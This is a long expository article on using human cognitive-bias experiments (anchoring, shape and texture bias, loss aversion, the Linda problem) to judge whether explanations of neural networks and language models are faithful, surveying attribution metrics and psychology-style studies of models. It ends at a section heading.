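# Human cognitive biases as a baseline for judging explanations of machine-learning models

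## What counts as an accurate explanation of a model, and why bring in human biases?

Explainable AI, also known as interpretability, is the study of why machine-learning models produce the outputs they do. A model learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules written by a programmer, and a large one contains billions of adjustable numbers, so its builders usually cannot tell from inspecting it why an input led to an output. Researchers have developed many methods for generating explanations but have had much more trouble telling which explanations are right. Some have turned to psychology, which has long studied the human mind, another system whose workings nobody can see directly. They draw in particular on research into cognitive biases, the systematic errors people make in judgment.

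In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) put 100 numerical questions to four language models, programs that learn to continue text. Before one question, whose true answer is 27 days, the prompt includes the number 49 in an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine. The models chose among nine fixed answers, and the researchers compared these choices with the models' choices when a string of Xs replaced the number. Across the 100 questions, a high number raised the average answer in all four models, and a low number (15, for the 27-day question) lowered it.

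Suppose someone asks why a model's answer to the 27-day question went up, and gets three explanations that cannot all be complete. The model's own written account cites facts about the subject but doesn't mention the slot machine. A heat map, which colours each word of the prompt by how much it contributed, puts nearly all its colour on the question. A diagram of the network's internals shows a path from the 49 to the answer.

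This trio is invented, but similar conflicts occur in practice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* how researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found a mixture of ordinary addition and something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. The model's own account described the schoolbook method of carrying digits and omitted the lookup table. Heat maps also conflict with one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites measurements of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the same inputs was below 0.5 (identical rankings would score 1). Some of this disagreement is to be expected, since the methods often compute different quantities.

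### Faithful and plausible

An explanation here is any statement, highlighted input, score or diagram that someone offers as the reason a model gave an output. An explanation method is a procedure that produces explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people often conflate. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

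Plausibility and faithfulness can each occur without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of an added component that learns from human-written explanations and then writes one for each of a model's decisions. The explanations will probably read well, but nothing in the component's training ties them to what the model did. If a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of the model's reasoning, that account may be worse than no explanation.

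Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had already made much the same distinction. "Descriptive" explanations match the model as closely as their format allows, while "persuasive" ones give up some of that match to suit the reader. Herman worried that researchers who score explanations by how users respond will come to favour persuasive ones, because the top-scoring styles get published and other researchers copy them.

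The US standards agency NIST calls faithfulness "explanation accuracy". Its report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from decision accuracy, which is whether the model's answer is correct. A model's answer can be correct while the explanation of how it got there is inaccurate, and vice versa.

Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they combined, but not to include every internal step. By that standard, an account of the 27-day answer that omits the slot machine is incomplete even if every sentence in it is true. Their position on soundness, meaning that the reasoning meets standards such as logic, seems unsettled. They say it is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly, but then include it among conditions that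 are jointly necessary. Biased answers are a good reason to leave soundness out, because an explanation of an answer influenced by the slot machine would be false if it made the model's bad reasoning look sound.

### Why there is usually nothing to check against

Checking faithfulness would be easy with ground truth, an independently known correct answer to compare the explanation with. For an explanation, the ground truth is whatever actually produced the model's answer, rather than the correct answer to the question, which is 27 days. Normally nobody has a record of what produced the model's answer, and people cannot simply write one down. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary."

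Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that established tests can even rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

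Two of those tests apply to explanations that pick out certain words of the input as the reason for the output. Write s for the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Then:

- sufficiency = s(full input) − s(chosen words only), where a lower score is better;
- comprehensiveness = s(full input) − s(input without the chosen words), where a higher score is better.

A made-up model judges whether film reviews are positive, and in one review only three words matter: "truly", "great" and "superb". The model gives the full review a 90% probability of being positive. With only "great", "superb" or both, the probability is 70%, and adding "truly" to any of these raises it to 90%. With "truly" alone, it is 50%. One explanation gives "great" as the reason for the model's judgement, and another gives "truly". Sufficiency measures how little the probability falls when only the cited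 word is kept, so "great" scores better, with a drop of 20 points against 40 for "truly". Comprehensiveness measures how much the probability falls when the cited word is deleted, so "truly" scores better, because deleting it lowers the probability by 20 points, while deleting "great" changes nothing as long as "superb" remains.

Neither test is faulty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring explanations to be faithful leaves some choices open, such as what exactly an explanation claims about the model and which comparisons are relevant to that claim. The setting can sometimes narrow these choices. For instance, a US lender that turns down a loan must state its principal reasons, and the purpose of that notice gives grounds for preferring some tests to others. Jacovi and Goldberg would ask how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.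 An explanation approximates a model and so loses information, which means that it will fail on some input.

The slot-machine question avoids part of the problem. The two prompts differ only in the number, so anyone who compares the answers knows that the number caused the shift. This provides partial ground truth, because a complete explanation of the shift has to mention the 49. Psychologists have spent decades designing comparisons like this to study people.

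### Cognitive biases and the wheel of fortune

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard of correct judgment, so scattered mistakes do not count. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), which set the pattern for this research, took most of its standards from probability theory and statistics.

One of their experiments shows how exact such a standard can be. Participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some heard that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that the pool had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a sketch equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a factor for how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer. That factor is the same for both groups of participants because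 they read the same sketches, so the first group's odds should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times the second group's. But the two groups gave essentially the same probabilities.

Their best-known demonstration concerns anchoring, the pull of an initial number on a later estimate. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The question was what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. Participants first said whether the true figure lay above or below the number on the wheel, and then reached their own estimate by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect. (Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic* adds that the experimenters had rigged the wheel to stop on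 10 or 65, a detail missing from the original description.)

The only standard here is that an arbitrary number should not affect the answer. The bias shows in the 20-point gap between the groups, so a researcher can detect it without knowing the true percentage. But because the evidence is a difference between groups, the experiment cannot show that any one participant who said 45 did so because of the wheel. A researcher can test this more directly in a model by giving it the same question with another number, or with none, whereas a person who has seen the wheel cannot answer again as if they had not.

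Why people anchor is less settled than whether they do. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number and adjust too little. They found a similar effect when the starting point came from people's own arithmetic. High-school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250. When the same product was written from 1 up to 8, the median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. A rival account holds that the anchor brings nearby values more readily to mind. According to *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025), researchers now see both accounts as too narrow to cover the full range of anchoring effects. So even in people, the experiment shows that the number affected the answers but doesn't show how. The same limit applies to anyone who uses anchoring to check an explanation of a model.

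The standard can also shift when the subject is a machine. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, define a language model's cognitive bias as a systematic, reproducible deviation from correct answers in tasks where the correct answer is computable. This definition doesn't cover quantities that have no correct answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that one model ignored anchors on familiar facts but gave answers very close to the anchor when asked about invented quantities. Using the anchor was arguably rational in the second case, because the model had no other information, even though the result looks like extreme bias.

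Anchoring carries over to models, but not every human bias does. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), anchoring was the only bias tested that consistently moved models in the same direction as people.

### Four uses of human psychology

No single author or document makes the case for using human biases as a baseline. The NIST report comes closest to an official statement, but it covers only the last of the four uses below. An early informal version is *cognitive biases in large language models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. It suggested that existing psychology could guide the evaluation of how models reason, and possibly serve as a benchmark. Researchers have also studied how biases distort people's reading of explanations. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) reviews twenty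 biases that might affect how people understand rules learned from data. The uses below instead use psychology as a reference for judging the model or its explanation.

One use of human biases is to borrow experiments from psychology and run them on a model to find out what it does. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) adapts a study of legal professionals, showing the model an irrelevant dice total before a shoplifting case and measuring the sentence its answers imply. The Alignment Forum post shows why the details of such experiments matter. Its small models seemed to avoid the classic error of rating a specific combination of facts as likelier than one of those facts alone. Then the author swapped the order of the options and found that the models had been favouring whichever came first. This use must assume that a model's answers under controlled changes reveal how it works, rather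 than how well it remembers a famous experiment.

A human bias can serve as a test case for explanations. The researcher plants a cue that is known to shift answers, confirms that it shifted this model's answer, and then checks whether an explanation identifies the cue. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) reran the United Nations question and variants of it on six models, and found that the score an attribution method gave to the anchor did not always move in the same direction as the estimate. The same check works on a model's explanation of its own answer. In both cases, the check relies on the assumption that a method that identifies a planted cause would also identify causes that nobody planted.

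**Human explanations as ground truth.** In the HateExplain dataset, annotators highlighted the parts of a text that could justify their decisions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, says that these highlights could serve as "ground-truth explanations", so that an explanation method scores well when it highlights the same words. The survey classifies this as a measure of plausibility. Treating the score as a measure of faithfulness assumes that the model reached its answer for the reasons a person would give.

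**Human self-knowledge as a benchmark.** Phillips and colleagues ask how well people explain their own decisions, and propose the result as a benchmark for machines. Their NIST review finds that people often make up reasons after the fact without noticing. It also records a disagreement over whether machines should match people or do much better. Using this benchmark assumes that accuracy about oneself means the same thing in a person and in a model, and that the human level is good enough for the job. The review's findings also cast doubt on using human annotations as the answer key, because the HateExplain annotators were explaining their own decisions, which people do unreliably.

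## How are psychology experiments used to explain a model?

Psychologists have inferred mental processes from behaviour since at least 1868. That year, the physiologist Franciscus Donders timed people on tasks that differed by one mental step, then subtracted one time from the other to estimate how long the step took. Modern accounts of attention, memory and language rest on the same kind of inference. Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *Artificial cognition*, argue that it should also work on neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, because a network, like the mind, is a black box.

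Unlike psychologists studying a mind, engineers can look inside a network, but Taylor and Taylor point out that some image classifiers contain more numbers than a person could read in 50 years. Their argument covers only psychology's methods, and they see no reason to expect its findings about people to hold for AI.

### The steps

The researcher picks an effect that psychologists have measured in people, such as anchoring, and builds inputs that differ only in the factor being tested. After recording the model's answers, the researcher looks for other explanations that would predict the same answers, and adds conditions in which those explanations would predict different ones. The researcher then proposes the explanation that fits all the results as the mechanism.

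The hard part is ruling out rival explanations. Taylor and Taylor give the example of PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network for self-driving cars. Its developers used a technique to highlight the parts of a road image that correlated with changes in steering, mostly contours on the ground. But those contours might only have accompanied the real cause, so the developers shifted the highlighted pixels, then all the other pixels, then the whole image. Shifting the highlighted pixels changed the steering about as much as shifting the whole image did, while shifting the other pixels changed it very little.

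Researchers can also test an explanation of a network by altering the network and checking that its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. It would be unethical to alter people in this way.

In one of their own experiments, Taylor and Taylor timed an image classifier that can stop early when a picture is easy. Its response times fell into five clear groups, and from these times alone they inferred that the network had exactly five points where it could stop. They could check this against the network's known structure, and it was correct. However, they had chosen this network because it could stop early, so they already knew what kind of mechanism to look for.

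### Shape against colour

The best-known use of the method on image classifiers draws on research into how children learn words. A child who hears a new word while someone points at an object could take it to mean the object, its colour or one of its parts. From about the age of two, children mostly apply the new word to other things of the same shape. Psychologists call this consistent tendency the shape bias, although it is not an error, since shape is a good guide to what things are called.

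Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether image classifiers have the same leaning. They used sets of three photographs: a probe object, an object with the probe's shape but another colour, and an object with the probe's colour but another shape. In one set the probe was a silver tuning fork, and the alternatives were a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. The classifier, Inception, had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the researchers matched the probe to whichever alternative had the more similar list. They then calculated:

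- shape bias = probes matched by shape ÷ all probes, where 0.5 means no leaning either way.

One trained network had a bias score of 0.68 on photographs from a child-development laboratory and 0.97 on photographs from the web. Fifteen copies, trained identically except for their random starting values, averaged 0.63 on the laboratory photographs (standard deviation 0.05) and 0.96 on the web photographs (standard deviation 0.04). All 15 labelled ordinary pictures almost equally well, and their accuracy did not predict the size of their bias. An explanation that fits one copy may therefore fit another less well. Barrett and Ritter (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks using Cognitive Psychology*, compare this to psychologists' rule against drawing conclusions from a single participant.

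The result is useful in practice. For example, someone building a fruit sorter on top of Inception should be careful, because colour often matters more than shape for telling fruit apart. But the result explains little, because it doesn't show how the network picks up shape, and Ritter and colleagues say that behavioural tests often cannot reveal this. The experiment also compared shape only with colour.

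### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested shape against a different cue, texture. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were then the standard design for image classifiers, and Inception is one.) They used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons to say what they had seen. The researchers left out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Of the remaining answers, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while those of the four CNNs tested did so 42.9%, 31.2%, 22.1% and 17.2% of the time.

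The network that scored 31.2%, GoogLeNet, belongs to the same Inception family that Ritter and colleagues had found to favour shape.

To test their explanation, Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. Its shape score rose from 22.1% to 81%, which suggests that the texture bias comes from the training pictures rather than the network's design. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached the same conclusion with milder changes. Standard training uses random crops, some as small as 8% of the picture, which often cut away the object's outline. Larger crops, longer training and added blur, noise and colour distortion raised ResNet-50's shape score from 19.5% to 62.2%, while its accuracy on ordinary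 photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

### Why the two experiments disagreed

The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because a network that relied most on texture, then shape, then colour would choose shape over colour and texture over shape.

The repainted images also differ from the pictures used in tests for children. Their texture covers the background as well as the object, whereas the objects shown to children have their own texture and stand against a neutral background. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) took the images made by Geirhos and colleagues and faded the background to white in steps. They scored the networks by matching sets of three pictures, as Ritter and colleagues had. Every network chose shape more often as the background faded. ResNet-50's shape choices rose from 2%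 to slightly above half, and several other networks reached 70–80%.

An untrained network with random settings also scored high for shape, perhaps because the matching shapes covered the same pixels. To test this, the researchers moved the objects to random positions, and the networks still chose shape more often than chance. That deals with the pixel problem, but a score that a network can get without learning anything is weak evidence about what other networks have learned. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did, which adds to the doubt.

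The human figure has problems too. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in such images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. Some of the 95.9% may reflect textures that people couldn't recognise. Kim and colleagues also criticise the shape score because it doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%.

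Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its normal accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys an object's overall shape. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the object's parts, it kept only 28%, while 20 human participants kept 76%. These results suggest that older networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning parts and edges. The two methods measure different things, since a network can classify by texture when cues conflict and still recognize most objects when texture is removed.

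Networks with standard training do classify many pictures of a cat with elephant skin as "elephant", as first reported. The evidence is much weaker for the broader explanation that they recognise ordinary objects by texture. ResNet-50's score for shape has ranged from 2% to 94%, depending on the training and the test.

The 94% comes from *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), which trained networks on pictures that started out blurred, faint and nearly colourless, as the world looks to a newborn, and gradually became clear. Two versions of this training on different picture sets gave scores of 0.90 and 0.94, close to the adult 0.96. The best of these networks recognised only 36% of abstract shapes hidden in scenes, but that was more than any other model in the comparison. Vision transformers, a newer design,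 may also use shape more than the older networks. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether information inside such models separates objects from their backgrounds. In most models it still did after the researchers randomised the textures, so shape is enough for the task, though the models may still use texture when it is available.

### The move to language models

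Language models made the method much easier to apply, because many psychology experiments are already short texts. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve classic problems. One was the Linda problem, which describes an outspoken, politically active woman. It then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second option cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but most people choose it, and so did GPT-3. GPT-3 got six of the twelve problems right, and its six mistakes were all ones that people commonly make.

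GPT-3 stopped appearing to reason like a person when Binz and Schulz slightly reworded the problems. In one problem, people see cards marked A, K, 4 and 7 and must choose which to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 gave the correct answer, A and 7, which most people miss. When they listed the same cards in another order, it answered A and K. They also changed a well-known puzzle about a bat and a ball so that it stated, absurdly, that the bat cost a dollar more than the bat. GPT-3 still gave the usual wrong answer, ten cents. The original problems are famous, so they may have been in its training text.

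Binz and Schulz therefore turned to experiments that a program could generate from scratch. In one, GPT-3 was given a story about chemicals in wine casks, in which substance A produces both B and C. Adding B by hand should make no difference to C, and GPT-3's predictions were right. The researchers then changed the story so that B produces A, which produces C. Now adding B should make C more common, but GPT-3 gave the same predictions as before, so its earlier success was probably an accident. Without the second story, the experiment would have supported the false explanation that GPT-3 was using the causal information it was given.

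Given a series of choices between gambles, GPT-3 showed three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people. For example, it weighed options differently when they were gains rather than losses. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found no anchoring in GPT-3, but Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, found some. They asked 14 questions, such as the length of the Mississippi, with and without a hint that the answer was above or below some number. When the number was 50% away from the truth, GPT-3's estimate moved towards it in 43% of cases and away from it in 11%, and in 32% the output was gibberish. But each hint was true, so a model whose first guess was far off could have moved towards the number by using the hint sensibly rather than through anchoring.

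### Biases as a source of ideas

Jones and Steinhardt relied less on psychology than Binz and Schulz did. They used human biases only to suggest where a model might fail, and then tested each suggestion on the model, which in their main experiments was Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model at the time. For instance, people's choices can depend on irrelevant wording, so Jones and Steinhardt put an unrelated, unfinished piece of code before a programming task. They counted a suspected failure as confirmed only if the model's accuracy fell and its mistakes were of the predicted kind. One such addition cut the share of tasks Codex solved from 32.9% to 2.4%, and 91.7% of its outputs contained the irrelevant line word for word.

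They also looked for something like anchoring by showing Codex a similar but faulty solution before the task. Codex often reused lines from it. Plain copying couldn't account for all of the outputs, because many mixed the faulty lines with new code.

People also tend to answer a hard question by substituting an easier one. The researchers thought Codex might similarly simplify complicated conditions, so they asked it for code that would delete only files that used all of several named software packages. When the request named three or more packages, Codex's code deleted the wrong files at least 80% of the time. Often it deleted any file that used even one of the packages.

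Jones and Steinhardt treat people as one "reference system" among several that could suggest failures to look for in models, and they warn that models may also fail in ways that no known system does. A search guided by human biases would probably miss those failures.

### Hundreds of experiments at once

Most of these studies covered a few experiments and a few models that are now obsolete. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format and ran them on 50 language models, the newest from April 2026. Many of the experiments have no correct answer, such as those in which participants judge how much blame someone deserves. The researchers therefore scored each model on how closely its average answers followed people's, using R², the square of the correlation between the two, where 1 is a perfect match. The best scores were 0.59 for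 text experiments, 0.58 for images and 0.43 for video. When they compared one half of the human participants with the other and adjusted for the smaller groups, the score was at least 0.92 in all three.

Larger models came closer to people, but progress was much slower than on tests of mathematics or coding. One possible reason is that the models now answer correctly where people make mistakes. Wu and colleagues could check this in only 11 experiments, where Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, was correct 73% of the time and people 79%. The difference was not statistically significant, so these experiments showed no sign that the model was more accurate than people.

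CogGym measures how closely models match people, but it doesn't explain what the models are doing. The match varied widely even between experiments from the same paper, so an average reveals little about what a model does in any one of them. Many of the original studies include the controlled comparisons needed to find out. Such a comparison might show that a model can work out what a character wants but not what the character would give up to get it. Wu and colleagues leave that analysis to future work.

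### When is a human bias a good reference?

Comparing a model with people is reliable only if the human result is reliable. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of their experiments with 521 new participants. These participants' average answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the gap between the model and people in these experiments is mostly real.

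Not every published effect would pass that check. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the originals, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Anchoring is one of the safer choices because it was among the strongest of the 13 effects that *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested on 6,344 people. Two of the 13 failed to replicate, including a claim that seeing an American flag makes people more conservative. A model that didn't show the flag effect would be consistent with the people in the replication, even though it would differ from the original paper.

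Researchers also need to know how large a bias is, and in whom. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) showed that psychology relies heavily on participants from Western, educated societies, who are often unusual. For example, the Müller-Lyer illusion uses arrowheads to make two equal lines look unequal. American students needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked the same, while San foragers in the Kalahari barely saw the illusion. A vision model immune to the illusion would therefore seem unlike humans if researchers compared it with the students, but not if they compared it with the foragers. Bias can also vary with age. Lu and colleagues report a shape score of 0.90 for four-year-olds and 0.96 for adults.

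Researchers also disagree about what counts as unbiased. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others defend ecological rationality, the view that many supposed biases are shortcuts that work well in the situations people usually face. The shape bias fits this description. Gigerenzer also disputes the Linda problem, because in everyday speech "probable" can mean something like "plausible given the story". When researchers ask instead how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, far fewer people make the mistake. Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had reported this kind of improvement themselves and had never claimed that the error was universal. If Gigerenzer is right, Binz and Schulz marked GPT-3 wrong for an answer that may have been based on a reasonable reading of the question.

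How much these problems matter depends on what a researcher takes from psychology. Comparing a network's 22% with people's 96% requires both numbers to be sound. Jones and Steinhardt took only an idea to test, so their results on Codex would stand even if the human bias behind the idea did not exist. They also didn't need an agreed standard of correctness. In another experiment, they asked Codex for a function that adds its inputs but has "product" in its name, and it usually wrote code that multiplied. Programmers may well name their functions more carefully than they describe them, in which case following the name is a sensible guess. Either way, the name changed the code, so an explanation of Codex's output that left out the name would be incomplete.

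## Does a model that shows a human bias reason as people do?

A researcher who finds a human bias in a model might explain it the way psychologists explain the same bias in people. This assumes that a model that makes the same error as people also reaches its answers by the same process. If that assumption held, decades of psychological research would supply the ground truth that explanations of models usually lack.

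A model that shows a human bias does not necessarily reason as people do, because different processes can produce the same errors. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, give the example of a digital clock, which predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly although the two have entirely different mechanisms.

An error that a model shares with people can be evidence that it also shares the process behind the error. By Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the error is if the process is shared than if it isn't. An unusual error that almost no other process could produce would be strong evidence. But language models learn from text written by people, which contains human errors and many descriptions of them. A model could learn to give the same biased answers from this text without learning the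 process that led people to them. Most human errors are therefore fairly likely whether or not the process is shared, which makes them weaker evidence.

### One average, several processes

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found a clear example of LLM agents and people showing the same bias through different processes. In one of their games, the player picks option A or option B each round. A always gives 0 points. B gives 1 point 90% of the time and loses 10 points 10% of the time, so on average it loses a tenth of a point per round (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1). Players aren't told the odds, but after each round they see the results of both options.

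Over 100 rounds, people chose B 71% of the time, and the models chose it 74% to 90% of the time. In a mirror-image game, B usually loses 1 point and occasionally gains 10, which makes it slightly better than A. People chose it only 28% of the time, and the models chose it 14% to 49% of the time. Psychologists call this pattern underweighting of rare events. People who learn the odds from experience act as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are.

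The models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024. Each played both in an ordinary chat and in a setting that restated the full history of results before every choice. In each setting, 40 copies played each game. The 110 human participants were spread over four games, with at least 25 in each.

An average reveals little about how a player chooses, as two invented players show. The sampler thinks back to three past rounds at random and picks the option that paid more in them overall. It chooses B unless B lost 10 points in one of those rounds, so it chooses B about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The copier picks whichever option paid more in the last round, except that in four rounds out of ten it tosses a coin. It chooses B 74% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5). Despite these similar averages, the players behave very differently just after B has lost 10 points. The sampler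 usually still picks B, because it has probably thought of other rounds. The copier picks B only if it tosses the coin and the coin lands on B, which happens 20% of the time.

Horowitz and Plonsky compared real choices with a strict version of the copier, which never chooses at random. Averaged over the four games, this rule matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and setting, and 67% of people's.

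Even the 67% figure overstates how closely people followed the rule. In the first game, the rule picks B in about 90% of rounds. A player who picked B 71% of the time and ignored the previous round would match the rule 67% of the time by chance (0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.1), which is what people scored in that game. The models scored 81% to 98%, which is 12 to 16 points more than the same calculation predicts for them.

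In another game, each round had an equal chance of B paying 9 and A nothing, or A paying 6 and B nothing. Gemini, given the full history, chose B nearly as often as people did (61% versus 65% of the time). But the copying rule matched 88% of Gemini's choices and only 58% of people's, where chance would give 50%.

GPT-4o mini's 49% in the mirror-image game, which came from the chat setting, is misleading in another way. A different rule, which repeats a choice only if it has just gained points, matched 92% of those choices. Since A never gains points in that game and B usually loses one, a player who follows this rule switches almost every round and so can appear indifferent between the options.

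People's choices also shift over the rounds after a loss in a way that the models' choices don't. In the first game, people were most willing to pick B three rounds after its rare loss, and then became more cautious again. Earlier experiments had found the same effect, with caution peaking 12 to 15 rounds after the event. The usual explanation is that people look for patterns in the results, although these games have none. The models avoided B in the round right after a loss, but one round later the loss had almost no effect on their choices.

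Unlike any of the models, people also tended to switch after any surprise, even one that should have reassured them. Those who had picked A and then saw that B would have lost them 10 points switched to B 58% of the time. When B would have earned them 1 point, they switched only 48% of the time.

It would therefore be wrong to explain these models' choices as a search for patterns, even though the models show the human bias and mostly show it more strongly than people do. The study is small, the models are old and cheap, and they had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing. Newer models may well follow other rules, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a shared bias doesn't guarantee a shared process.

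### Where a model's biases come from

Huang and colleagues point out that human mental shortcuts developed under evolutionary pressure and limited resources, while a model's biases come from statistical patterns in its training data. The two main stages of training are pretraining, in which a model learns to continue a vast amount of text, and finetuning, in which it learns from examples of instructions with good responses.

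Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, investigated whether pretraining or finetuning matters more for a model's biases. They finetuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination. They then tested the resulting models for 32 biases. Bias scores were more alike among models that shared pretraining than among models that shared instruction data, which suggests that pretraining matters more. Finetuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

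The grouping was loose, however. On a scale where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones, sorting the models by pretraining scored 0.10, by instruction data 0.03, and at random 0.01. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text they learned from. Some biases were also nearly absent with one random seed and much stronger with another.

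Even if we knew where a model's bias came from, we would still not know how the model reaches its biased answers. It could learn from human text to reason as people do, or it could learn only which answers people tend to give.

*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) looked for the shallower kind of learning in GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. The researchers invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that the two had the same value but that people preferred, for example, 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This preference doesn't show which currency people like, since 12 is more than 11. The models then chose between a sure payment in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability.

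Both models took the sure payment more often when it came in the currency that people had picked. The effect was about as strong as in a version where people actually preferred one currency, taking 11 units of it over 12 of the other. In its written answers, GPT-4o inferred every time that people preferred the currency they had picked. But in the version with a real preference, the effect shrank by more than half when following people meant accepting half as much money.

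A further experiment concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Researchers often measure it with a ratio, λ:

- λ = weight given to a loss ÷ weight given to an equal gain, where 1 means no bias.

The models read about an invented experiment in which people could accept or reject bets on a coin toss, and then decided on the same bets themselves. When the people in the experiment had mostly avoided risky bets, Qwen's λ averaged 1.74. When the people had mostly accepted them, Qwen's λ averaged about 0.93, which is a slight bias in the opposite direction. GPT-4o's λ changed less, from about 1.24 to 1.07. The number of participants in the experiment, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference.

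A line or two about other people's behaviour was thus enough to create or reverse loss aversion in Qwen. The bias could therefore come from copying others, without any particular sensitivity to losses. But the experiments tested copying from a prompt, and they only suggest that models copy from their training text in the same way. They also had no human participants, who might have copied others too.

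In Yechiam and Tarabeih's most striking result, GPT-4o showed strong loss aversion (1.79) after reading the abstract of a paper that reported a lot of it in people, and hardly any (1.04) after reading one that reported little. They suggest that research on biases could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the result is weaker than it looks, because the model may simply have been following its prompt, which told it to answer using only the information in the abstract.

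### Newer models share fewer of the biases

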